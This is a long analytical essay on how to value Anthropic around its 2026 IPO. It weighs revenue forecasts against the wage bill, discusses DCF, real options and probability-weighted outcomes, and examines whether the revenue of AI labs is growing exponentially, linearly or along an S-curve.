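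But optimists can't assume a high elasticity everywhere. Spending on contract reviews or computer code may more than double because clients move money from other things. If the price of nearly all work fell by 80%, clients would have few other things to move money from, and total spending can't exceed total income for long. People also need some tasks done only once. A company files one tax return a year and won't file more because the price has fallen.

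Doing eleven times as much work would also take far more computing power. Revenue would be higher than if demand were fixed, but the margin could be lower. If the price barely covered the cost of running the models, the extra sales would add little to the company's value.

Spending by existing customers is consistent with high elasticity but can't show what the elasticity is. Trefis reports that clients that spent $2 million with Anthropic one year spent an average of $10 million the next, and corpwaters estimates that the cost of providing any given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year. But many of these clients were still introducing AI, and the models they bought were improving, so their spending might have risen even if prices had stayed the same.

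### Revenue without lost jobs

A lab can also earn money by making workers more productive without replacing them. Suppose AI makes an employee who earns $100,000 a year 20% more productive, and the extra output is worth $20,000 to the employer. If the lab gets half of that gain, it earns $10,000. To reach $600 billion of revenue this way, the lab would have to serve workers who together earn $6 trillion, or 44% of the US wage bill.

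This is a counterexample to the claim that only mass replacement can justify the price, but it assumes that the lab keeps a large share of the gain. If competition reduced that share to a fifth, the lab would earn $4,000 per worker and would need customers whose employees earn $15 trillion in total, more than all US workers earn. The sceptics' conclusion would then be much more reasonable, at least for a company that sells only in the US.

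Some of the work AI does might never have been done by a paid employee. NeoCognition, a Silicon Valley start-up, spends about $600,000 a month on Claude, one of its founders told 陆, and its staff often run seven or eight AI agents at a time. At $70,000 a year per worker, that spending would pay for about 100 employees, whom a young company might never have hired. Another entrepreneur told 陆 that he had organized a team of 20 two years earlier and now got more done with a core team of two, partly because of AI. The first case looks mostly like new work and the second more like replacement, but the lab's revenue figures would look the same in both.

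Estimates of how many jobs are "exposed" to AI don't show how much pay it will displace. A researcher explains in a talk published by the Atlanta Fed (2026) that exposure means only that a job has some potential use for the technology, which could help the worker or replace them. The total wages in exposed jobs therefore include the pay of workers whom AI might help rather than replace.

Anthropic's growth gives a rough test of the mechanical conversion. Its third-quarter revenue run rate of $68 billion is 0.5% of the US wage bill. If that revenue equals 20% of the wages its AI displaces, all sales are in the US and there is no new demand, its AI would already have displaced about 2.5% of American pay.

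The available studies don't show anything that clear. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* reports that economists at the investment firm Apollo compared 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programmers and customer service staff, with less exposed ones and found no significant effect on employment. A Stanford analysis of payroll data, cited by corpwaters, showed a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, but the end of cheap borrowing may explain part of it. Much of Anthropic's revenue is only months old and some comes from abroad, so larger effects could still appear. For now, the evidence fits a mixture of assistance, new work and some replacement better than a fixed loss of pay for each dollar of revenue.

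### Wages respond too

The Apollo study did find an effect on pay. After 2023, real wages in the exposed occupations grew by 6.7 percentage points less than in the others. The economists put the loss at $28 billion a year for about 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. Part of the gap may exist because data center construction has raised the pay of electricians and builders, whose jobs are among the less exposed.

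If AI is holding down wages, it is also shrinking the wage bill used to value AI companies. Suppose workers who used to charge $100 for a task accept $80 because they fear replacement. An AI that costs $20 now saves the employer $60 instead of $80, so the lab has less room to raise its price. The employer saves $20 on wages even if it never buys AI, and that saving adds nothing to the lab's revenue. A fall in wages is therefore poor evidence that the lab's sales will rise.

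Pay could also rise for people whose work AI makes more valuable. A lawyer who supervises ten automated reviews may earn more than one who does a single review by hand. Total wages could then grow while AI takes over a large share of today's tasks, and a forecast based on the old wage bill would miss both changes.

### Checking a revenue forecast

According to 金融界, Damodaran wrote in October that an AI company's value depends on how large the AI market becomes and how much of it the company wins. Wages can help estimate the market's size if one year's revenue is compared with the same year's wages. The table makes this comparison for several forecasts of Anthropic's revenue and one reverse DCF. It assumes that the US wage bill of $13.5 trillion and worldwide knowledge-work pay of $40 trillion are 2026 figures and grow by 4% a year. The last two columns use a 20% capture rate and assume no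 new demand.

| Source of the revenue figure | Revenue | Revenue as a share of US pay | Work displaced, share of US pay | Work displaced, share of world knowledge-work pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2028 | $195bn | 1.3% | 7% | 2% |
| PitchBook, needed in 2030 for $965bn | $345–450bn | 2.2–2.8% | 11–14% | 4–5% |
| Morningstar, 2031 | $360bn | 2.2% | 11% | 4% |
| Damodaran's worst case, 2036 | $200bn | 1.0% | 5% | 2% |
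| Damodaran's main case, 2036 | $1tn | 5.0% | 25% | 8% |
| Damodaran's best case, 2036 | $1.5tn | 7.5% | 38% | 13% |
| New Constructs, needed in 2035 for $2tn | $3.6tn | 18.7% | 94% | 32% |

Anthropic's forecast for 2028 passes this check fairly easily. Customers would have to spend the equivalent of 1.3% of US pay, and not all of them would be in the US. The revenue Rolfes thought necessary to justify the May valuation would be harder to reach, but it is still a small part of worldwide pay.

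Damodaran's main case is harder to judge. Eight percent of the world's knowledge work is an enormous amount for one company, and rival labs will seek revenue from the same employers. The figure looks less extreme if cheaper work creates a lot of new demand or if AI earns much of its money by assisting workers. Someone who rejects both possibilities and expects a capture rate of 10% should find $1 trillion hard to believe, because the displaced share would double to 17% of worldwide knowledge-work pay and 50% of US pay.

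The revenue in New Constructs' calculation is so large that it would be implausible under almost any assumptions. If Anthropic had an after-tax margin of only 10%, the comparison with wages would strongly support New Constructs' view that a $2 trillion price was too high. But at Damodaran's higher margin, the required revenue is only $1.7 trillion, and the displaced share of worldwide knowledge-work pay falls from 32% to 15%. The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, which can't be estimated from the size of the wage bill.

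## The view that no forecast can fix the value

Ludovic Phalippou thinks nobody can know Anthropic's future margins, or most of the other numbers in a long forecast, such as its cash flow in 2045. On November 11, 2026, the day after the company announced its price range, he published a valuation of "under $1 billion", less than a thousandth of the $1.4 trillion at the top of that range. He doesn't object to the arithmetic of a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation, and he allows that it may work for a mature electricity utility. But Anthropic's main product did not exist in its present form a few years ago, and the leading company in its industry can change within months.

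Costs are hard to predict because the company sells software but depends on a huge amount of equipment. About half of its $901 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments fall after 2030. Phalippou asks how much of the money from AI will go to chipmakers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers rather than to the labs.

Competition makes revenue uncertain too. In March 2026 only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each. On the site's scale, a 22-point lead means users prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. Large customers can also leave. The British fintech company Revolut made a Chinese open model the default for 2,000 engineers and cut its AI coding costs by 90% (胡, 2026, *让2000名工程师使用中国大模型，这家英国企业实现了“词元自由”*).

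Even short-term forecasts for Anthropic have been wrong. Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* repeats a forecast that the company would spend close to $19 billion on computing power in 2026, nearly as much as its revenue for the year. That implies revenue of roughly $20 billion, but Anthropic passed $33 billion in nine months. The error was in shareholders' favor, but it makes a forecast for 2036 harder to trust.

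Phalippou jokes that the difference between a $1 trillion estimate and a $1.5 trillion one is probably whether the analyst assumed perpetual growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the rebuilt version of Damodaran's valuation, the extra half point of growth adds less than $60 billion, because faster growth also requires more investment. Revenue and margins over the next ten years affect the value far more, and he says nobody knows them.

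### What "under $1 billion" means

Phalippou also works back from the price. At 25 times yearly earnings, a $1.4 trillion company needs $56 billion of profit, which takes $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. The required profit and revenue would both be about 2.6 times as large if the profit took ten years to arrive and investors wanted a 10% annual return in the meantime. He accepts that Anthropic could reach $280 billion, or substantially more, but asks what evidence lets anyone attach a meaningful probability to it.

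Given that concession, "under $1 billion" makes more sense as a protest than as an estimate. If Anthropic had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth $1.4 trillion in today's money and was otherwise worthless, its expected value would still be $1.4 billion. Phalippou says he has no DCF model to support the figure, and he suspects that the analysts with trillion-dollar figures know no more than he does about what the AI industry will look like in five years.

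He has a higher opinion of valuation in private equity. Stock market analysts try to work out what a company is worth. A private buyer, according to *Valuation Book*, a PE Laid Bare page about Phalippou's book, asks "what can I pay and still deliver the return I promised?" The answer is only the most that this buyer can offer. The buyer usually controls the company as well, so it can carry out its business plan and replace managers who don't follow it. Someone who buys Anthropic shares can do neither, since the founders hold a majority of the votes.

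But a private buyer still has to forecast the price at which it will sell.

### Three inputs

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a calculator with three inputs: Anthropic's 2028 revenue, the share of it that becomes profit, and how many times that profit investors will pay for the company. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

Value = 2028 revenue × profit margin × profit multiple

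If Anthropic has revenue of $195 billion (the middle of its forecast) and a 20% profit margin, and is valued at 25 times its profit, it is worth $975 billion. The table shows how this value changes when each of the three inputs changes separately, and then when all three change together.

| Input changed | Low input | Value | High input | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2028 | $100bn | $500bn | $250bn | $1.25tn |
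| Profit margin | 10% | $488bn | 30% | $1.46tn |
| Profit multiple | 14 | $546bn | 34 | $1.33tn |
| All three | | $140bn | | $2.55tn |

None of these inputs is outlandish. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic's run rate had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, so $100 billion in 2028 would mean growth had nearly stopped. New Constructs assumed a 10% margin, and Damodaran's August calculation used 30%. That calculation implied a multiple of 14, while the Nasdaq 100 average was 34. Yet the highest answer is 18 times the lowest. The answers are also values for 2028, and discounting them for two years at 10% would reduce each by 17%.

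The extreme results are less far-fetched than they look, because strong competition would lower all three inputs together.

### The right to stop

A single forecast of a company's cash flows leaves out the company's ability to change its plans as it learns more. Economists including Stewart Myers, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed real options theory to value that flexibility. A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right to make a business decision, such as building a second factory if the first one's product sells well. Economics Online treats Anthropic's newer products, including coding agents and cybersecurity tools, as real options. The company pays for research on each and can expand the ones that customers want.

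Suppose a lab spends $10 billion developing a product and then learns whether demand is strong or weak, which are equally likely. To sell the product widely, it has to spend another $100 billion on data centers, which will bring in $180 billion if demand is strong and $40 billion if it is weak. All amounts are present values.

If the lab has to build the data centers whatever it learns about demand, it would bring in $110 billion on average and spend $110 billion, so the project is worth nothing. If it can stop, it builds only when demand is strong. That gives it a 50% chance of an $80 billion gain, which is worth $40 billion on average, or $30 billion after subtracting the $10 billion spent on development. The right to stop accounts for all $30 billion, because it removes a 50% chance of losing $60 billion on the data centers.

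The next table changes how far apart the two outcomes are but keeps their average at $110 billion.

| Strong demand | Weak demand | Project if the lab must build | Project if the lab can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120bn | $100bn | $0 | $0 |
| $180bn | $40bn | $0 | $30bn |
| $200bn | $20bn | $0 | $40bn |

With more uncertainty, the lab gains more in the good outcome but loses no more in the bad one, because in that case it doesn't build. In the first row the right to stop is worthless, since the data centers recover their cost even when demand is weak. Uncertainty therefore adds value only when it creates outcomes in which the lab would stop, and only if investors don't demand a much higher return for the extra risk.

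Labs often have to order computing power before they know what demand will be. Suppose the lab in the second row must commit to the data centers in advance and can avoid only a fifth of the cost by stopping. If demand is weak, stopping loses $80 billion and carrying on loses $60 billion, so the right to stop is worth nothing because the lab would carry on anyway.

This matters for Anthropic because it was locked into about 80% of the computing commitments in its draft prospectus. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Anthropic might be able to resell capacity it doesn't need, but demand for computing power could easily be weak at the same time as demand for Claude.

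The Economics Online example doesn't support presenting real options as a replacement for DCF, because it still needs a probability and two cash flow forecasts. An analyst could also get the $30 billion from a DCF that treats the two outcomes separately and lets the lab stop in the weak one. Real options correct a forecast that follows only one path, but they don't supply the knowledge that Phalippou says is missing.

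### When an unlikely outcome carries the price

Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of being worth $300 billion, both as present values. Its expected value is:

0.10 × $10 trillion + 0.90 × $300 billion = $1.27 trillion

The most likely outcome is less than a quarter of that price. The low outcome has so little effect on the calculation that the company would still be worth $1 trillion if that outcome were zero. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026) mentions reports that Anthropic has asked some job candidates whether they could accept its shares falling to zero.

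The company is worth $785 billion if the high outcome has a 5% probability, and $1.76 trillion if the probability is 15%. Phalippou's objection is strongest here, because each percentage point adds $97 billion and it is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish 10% from 15%.

These are present values, so the company's future value would be higher in either outcome. In ten years, with a 10% discount rate and no payments to shareholders before then, it would be worth about $778 billion or $25.9 trillion. Investors who paid $1.27 trillion have a 90% chance of losing 39% of their money and a 10% chance of multiplying it by 20.

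A later fall in the price would therefore be only weak evidence that the buyers had been foolish. A sceptic who gives the high outcome a 1% chance would value the company at $397 billion. If the low outcome happens, the sceptic will have given it a probability of 99% and the buyers 90%, so the result favors the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. The high outcome would favor the buyers by 10 to 1, but they themselves give it only a 10% chance.

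Famous successes are also misleading, because people pick them once the outcome is known. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures invested in Anthropic in 2023 at a valuation of more than $4 billion, when Anthropic had no revenue. Menlo then raised a fund of over $500 million to invest at a valuation of $18 billion, though it was not allowed to show its backers any financial forecasts. Three of those backers have each made more than $1 billion on paper, according to an interview with Menlo's Matt Murphy on 虎嗅网. Murphy expects most of the 70 or more newer model labs to end badly. An investor who held all of them could eventually compare the average result with the prices paid, but the buyer of a single company gets only one result. Quarterly margins and revenue are a better test of the reasoning behind a price than the final outcome alone.

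### Replies

Every buyer relies on a forecast, even an unstated one. Coatue, an investment firm that co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round at $380 billion, told investors that the company could be worth $1.995 trillion in 2030 and $2.413 trillion in 2031, according to Newcomer (2026). By December 4, 2026, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation had passed the 2030 figure. Coatue's timing was years off, but because it had stated its forecast, its investors could see what they were relying on and dispute it.

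Phalippou could answer that people who can't judge the shares can leave them alone, which requires no forecast. That is sensible for one saver, but every share has an owner, who still has to decide at what price they would sell.

Valuation also doesn't require a single confident prediction. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, calls his estimate "My (but not the) Anthropic Valuation", and he published a wide range of revenue alongside it. A reverse calculation, which works out what a company would have to achieve to justify its price, requires even less. Phalippou's own figure of $280 billion comes from such a calculation. A reader who is sure that Anthropic can't reach it can reject the price without estimating the probability of anything else, but the figure doesn't show whether the price is fair if the company might reach it.

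Doubt about forecasts can also help the optimists, because an option with no upper limit on its value can be used to justify any price. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer The Blind Squirrel (2026), quotes a saying among Silicon Valley investors that "the average of zero and infinity is infinity". The writer replies that an investor who believed this would need to buy only one share, and replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, about a year of the world's output. Even with that limit, a 1.25% chance of success would justify a price of $1.5 trillion, and a 5% chance would justify $6 trillion.

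The remedy is to work out what the high outcome would require. In the earlier example, the company has to be worth $25.9 trillion in ten years. At a 10% discount rate and 4% growth, that value requires about $1.56 trillion of free cash flow a year, or $6.2 trillion of revenue if a quarter of revenue becomes free cash flow. In June Damodaran was willing to accept $5 trillion or $6 trillion as the size of the entire AI market. A buyer who gives the $10 trillion outcome a 10% chance therefore has to expect a much larger market, or a company that turns far more of its revenue into free cash flow.

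## Will AI revenue keep growing faster than a straight line?

Damodaran values Anthropic at about five times as much in his best revenue case as in his worst, using the same margin and discount rate. Much of the disagreement over the price of AI labs is therefore about growth. Optimists say the labs' revenue is growing exponentially, and sceptics reply that no company grows that way for long. The labs now have long enough revenue records to test some of these claims.

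### Three shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same number of dollars in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the dollars added keep rising. An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then slows as it nears a ceiling. The usual formula for one is:

Revenue = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and m is the time when revenue reaches half the ceiling. In the table, all three companies start with revenue of 10. One adds 10 each period, another doubles each period, and the third nearly doubles at first but has a ceiling of 1,000.

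| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 139 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 393 |
| 8 | 90 | 2,560 | 721 |
| 10 | 110 | 10,240 | 912 |

The percentage growth rate declines over time whether revenue follows a straight line or an S-curve, so a falling rate rules out only exponential growth. To tell the other two apart, an analyst has to look at the dollars of revenue added each year. That amount stays constant on a straight line, while on an S-curve it rises until revenue reaches half its ceiling and then shrinks. Before that point, an S-curve looks much like an exponential, and the data give very little indication of where the ceiling is.

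### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue growth looks exponential. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, so it grew 9-fold and then 12-fold. The roughly $50 billion expected for 2026 would be an 11-fold rise.

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion a year later, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives a figure of $4 billion for July 2025. The latest figure is $81 billion at October 31, 2026, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

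| Date | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1bn |
| July 2025 | $4bn |
| End of 2025 | $9bn |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | $30bn |
| Late May 2026 | $47bn |
| July 2026 | $65bn |
| October 31, 2026 | $81bn |

Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic had grown "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. This has to be a yearly rate, since its run rate went from $9 billion to about $30 billion that quarter, and tripling four times multiplies a number by 81. If Anthropic had kept tripling every quarter, its run rate would have passed $700 billion by the end of the year.

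Sacra's estimate for July implies that the run rate rose by $18 billion in about two months after late May, and then by only $16 billion in about three months. Actual revenue shows the same slowdown. The table combines quarterly figures from Parekh and from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with figures for the missing quarters of 2025 calculated from Sacra's totals.

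| Quarter | Revenue | Dollars added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $0.41bn | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $0.60bn | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $0.66bn | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $2.69bn | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $6.82bn | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $5.40bn | 47% |

Anthropic's revenue grew by about $1.4 billion less in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The third quarter is the only one in the table in which revenue grew more slowly than a straight line.

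Three quarters of revenue are too few to show whether Anthropic has passed the middle of an S-curve, because an S-curve always fits three points perfectly. The curve fitted to the first three quarters of 2026 levels off at $19.5 billion a quarter, or $78 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate passed that level in October, a month after the third quarter ended.

Growth had also slowed during 2025, from 109% to 48%, before jumping to 132%. *Anthropic could surpass OpenAI in annualized revenue by mid-2026*, a short Epoch AI analysis from early 2026, estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing $1 billion, against 3.4-fold for OpenAI, but that Anthropic's rate had dropped to about sevenfold since July 2025. The slowdown did not last, and Anthropic's run rate rose about sixteenfold in the full year from July 2025. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by the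 summer, as Epoch had predicted.

Anthropic's October run rate suggests that its revenue is growing roughly in a straight line, though a single good month could change that. Third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion at an annual rate, and October's was about $13 billion higher. If revenue keeps rising at that pace, the fourth quarter will bring in about $22 billion. That is close to the $22.4 billion Anthropic would make if it added as many dollars as in the third quarter, and below the $24.9 billion it would make if it grew by the same percentage.

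Anthropic says it expects growth to slow, possibly significantly, as it gets larger and the market matures. Ehsan found this warning in the fine print of the filing that announced the $81 billion run rate (*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026). Companies include such warnings in prospectuses partly for legal protection, so it isn't a forecast.

### Why the third quarter slowed

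Damodaran blames OpenAI's gains, scarce computing power and cheaper open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts more weight on the products. He says users disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus, one of its main models, its Fable model had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, and he expects growth to pick up again in the fourth.

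Price cuts explain part of the shortfall. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without the cuts, and with the same usage, revenue would have risen by $6.0 billion, still less than the second quarter's increase of $6.8 billion. The cuts therefore explain at most about two fifths of the shortfall, and probably less, because customers would have used somewhat less at the old prices.

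Growth in 2025 offers little support for the seasonal explanation. It slowed that summer, but slowed again in the autumn instead of recovering. One year is a poor test, though, especially as Anthropic's customers were different then.

OpenAI's gains are a better candidate. Its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, by the account of 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, up from less than $7 billion. An extra $3 billion or so is more than enough to cover what Anthropic fell short by. (The comparison flatters Anthropic a little because, as Futurum points out, its accounting produces a higher headline figure.)

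A shortage of computing power could also explain the figures. Shao reports that Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity that quarter, as it does when customer demand or its own research needs more than it has secured. A company that had run out of customers would have had less reason to pay extra. The distinction matters because new data centers will relieve a shortage, but customers who left for a better or cheaper model may leave again.

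### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI was the larger company until 2026. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), gave its annualised revenue as $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion at the end of 2024 and more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) put it at over $40 billion by August 2026, but warned that the two labs may calculate the figure differently.

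| Date | OpenAI's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2bn |
| End of 2024 | $6bn |
| End of 2025 | Over $20bn |
| August 2026 | Over $40bn |
| End of September 2026 | About $50bn |
| End of November 2026 | About $50bn |

OpenAI's revenue then stopped rising. The Wall Street Journal reported in December that it had ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays this and one reason for it, the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models released in mid-November. In October, OpenAI had reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, which would have required 40% growth in one quarter.

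GPT-6.2 can't be the whole reason, because revenue had already been flat for weeks when it came out. In *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, the data company TickerTrends (2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, during which OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. From October 2 to November 25 it rose by only 1.9%. TickerTrends' late-November estimate of $56 billion is well above the Journal's figure, but both sources show revenue flattening.

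Existing customers stopped raising their spending, according to the insiders Landymore cites. New customers were still arriving, and ChatGPT passed 100 million paying users in early December. Advertising revenue grew from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, only about 6% of the total. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that it was still very early in realising the technology's economic potential.

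OpenAI's two flat months don't show that revenue has reached a ceiling, and neither did Anthropic's third quarter. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $68 billion to $81 billion while OpenAI's was flat, and in the summer Anthropic had slowed while OpenAI sped up. The simplest explanation is that customers move some of their spending to whichever lab has the better model at the time. If so, neither company's revenue is a good guide to the growth of the whole market. Some of the spending may also have moved to Google, which had won customers with a new model by late November.

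### What could speed growth up

Improving reliability is the best reason to expect sudden jumps in demand. Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Raising its accuracy on each step to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task to about 90%.

The amount a customer will pay can change by more than the success rate. Suppose a finished task is worth $100 and a failure costs $60 to clean up. At a 35% success rate, the average attempt loses the customer about $4, so they wouldn't use the AI even if it were free. At 90%, the average attempt is worth about $85, so a modest technical improvement has created a new market. If the task has a hundred steps instead of ten, 99% reliability per step brings the success rate down to 37%, and it takes 99.9% to get back to 90%. Longer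 tasks could therefore become profitable one group after another, each bringing a burst of spending.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. A system that checks its own work can do much better, and one with a persistent misunderstanding can do worse.

METR's measurements suggest that the tasks AI models can complete are quickly getting longer. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's January 2026 update put the doubling time at about four months for models released since 2023. In February, METR estimated a length of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus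 4.6, with a wide range of 6 to 98 hours because few of its test tasks were that long.

Few businesses would pay for work that fails half the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, a model that succeeds at 14.5-hour tasks half the time would succeed 90% of the time at tasks of about 2.2 hours. The task length for 90% success would double as often as the length for 50% success, so demand could still rise fast, but from a much lower starting point than one based on the 14.5-hour figure. METR's tasks are also neater than most paid work.

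Agents add to revenue in a different way, because a single request can use far more computing power than a chat does. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that Opus 5.5 reads and $20 per million that it writes. A chat answer that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 therefore costs the user 1.8 cents. If the same user runs an agent that calls the model 50 times, reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 each time, the cost is $9 before discounts for repeated text, or 500 times as much.

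This helps explain how Anthropic could grow so quickly without a similar increase in customers. Usage charges brought in 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21%. If the ninefold rise in spending applied to all existing customers, they would account for 65% to 75% of the past year's revenue.

The last mechanism, which Khan discusses, is AI that speeds up AI research. Revenue could then grow faster than exponentially for a time. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. But faster research brings in money only if the lab has the computers to run the new models and customers who want them. A rival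 whose research speeds up just as much could take those customers.

### What could slow it down

Anthropic's contracts give a rough idea of how much it can sell. In the third quarter it took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. It has committed to spend $69.8 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. At the same ratio, that would support revenue of about $120 billion. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by the same dollar amount as in the third quarter, it will total about $122 billion over those twelve months, so Anthropic has ordered roughly enough capacity for revenue to grow in a straight line.

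Growth of 47% every quarter would bring in $194 billion and require about $113 billion of computing. Anthropic would have to find another $43 billion worth at short notice, in a market where it already pays extra, unless it got more revenue from each computer. It could do that with more efficient models or by giving customers some of the capacity it now uses for research. At the second quarter's ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing, the committed spending supports $145 billion of revenue.

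Customers' budgets also limit growth. Khan at Morningstar estimated that large American companies that use Claude heavily spend less than 0.1% of their costs on it. That leaves plenty of room for now, but another year of ninefold growth would raise the share to nearly 1%, and a second year would raise it to about 8%, which is more than most companies could spend without cutting something else. Ninefold annual growth therefore can't continue for long, even if customers are delighted with the product.

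In the third quarter, the sales Anthropic had contracted but not yet recorded rose 28%, from $10.8 billion to $13.8 billion, while its revenue rose 47%. This is weak evidence about future growth, since most customers pay by usage and never sign for a fixed amount.

Price cuts slow revenue growth unless usage rises enough to make up for them. So far, usage has grown by much more than prices have fallen, but OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that this isn't guaranteed.

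Another risk to growth is saturation in coding, which drove most of it. Programmers adopted these tools early, and a lab can gain each of them as a new customer only once. To keep growing, it has to move into law, finance and other office work, where it may compete with its own customers. According to Sacra, Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product.

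Revenue from each kind of work may follow its own S-curve. A company's total revenue can still grow exponentially if new curves keep starting, each larger than the last, but it will look flat for a while if the next curve starts late.

### Who is using AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. A quarter said they had, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). This fits the idea that the software industry is closer to saturation than the rest of the economy.

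If every American business adopted AI, the number of users would rise fourfold at most. The businesses that haven't adopted it yet are probably smaller, since large ones tend to adopt first. More adoption alone can't multiply revenue by ten, so most of the growth has to come from customers spending more.

In Gallup's survey of US employees for the third quarter of 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily. Most people who have tried it at work don't yet depend on it. Usage may have a lot of room to grow, or many people may have tried AI and found little use for it.

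McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026*, has the least encouraging results for the labs. In it, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. A company that sees no effect on profit will find it harder to justify a larger AI budget next year. But the results are based on managers' own judgements, and benefits such as faster work are easy to miss in company accounts.

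All three surveys count people or firms, whereas the labs' revenue increasingly comes from agents. Sacra describes an Anthropic experiment in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. At Opus 5.5's list prices, those tokens would cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many the agents read and how many they wrote. A survey would count the researcher in charge as one daily user. Revenue can therefore grow fast while the survey counts grow slowly, as has happened in 2026, but it then depends on a small group. About 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past twelve months.

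### From $81 billion to $1 trillion

In Damodaran's main case, Anthropic's revenue approaches $1 trillion in 2036. To get there from the October run rate of $81 billion, it would have to grow 28.6% a year for ten years, a 12.3-fold increase. That is less than the 35% a year needed from expected 2026 revenue of $50 billion, because the run rate already includes this year's growth.

Straight-line growth would produce most of the revenue implied by growth of 28.6% a year. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, its annualised revenue would grow by about $86 billion a year. At the slower pace from July to October, it would grow by about $64 billion a year. The table extends both rates from October's annualised revenue of $81 billion and compares the results with published forecasts.

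| Year | Adding $64bn a year | Adding $86bn a year | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $188bn | $225bn | $190–200bn (Anthropic) |
| 2031 | $380bn | $484bn | About $360bn (Morningstar) |
| 2036 | $700bn | $916bn | About $1tn (Damodaran) |

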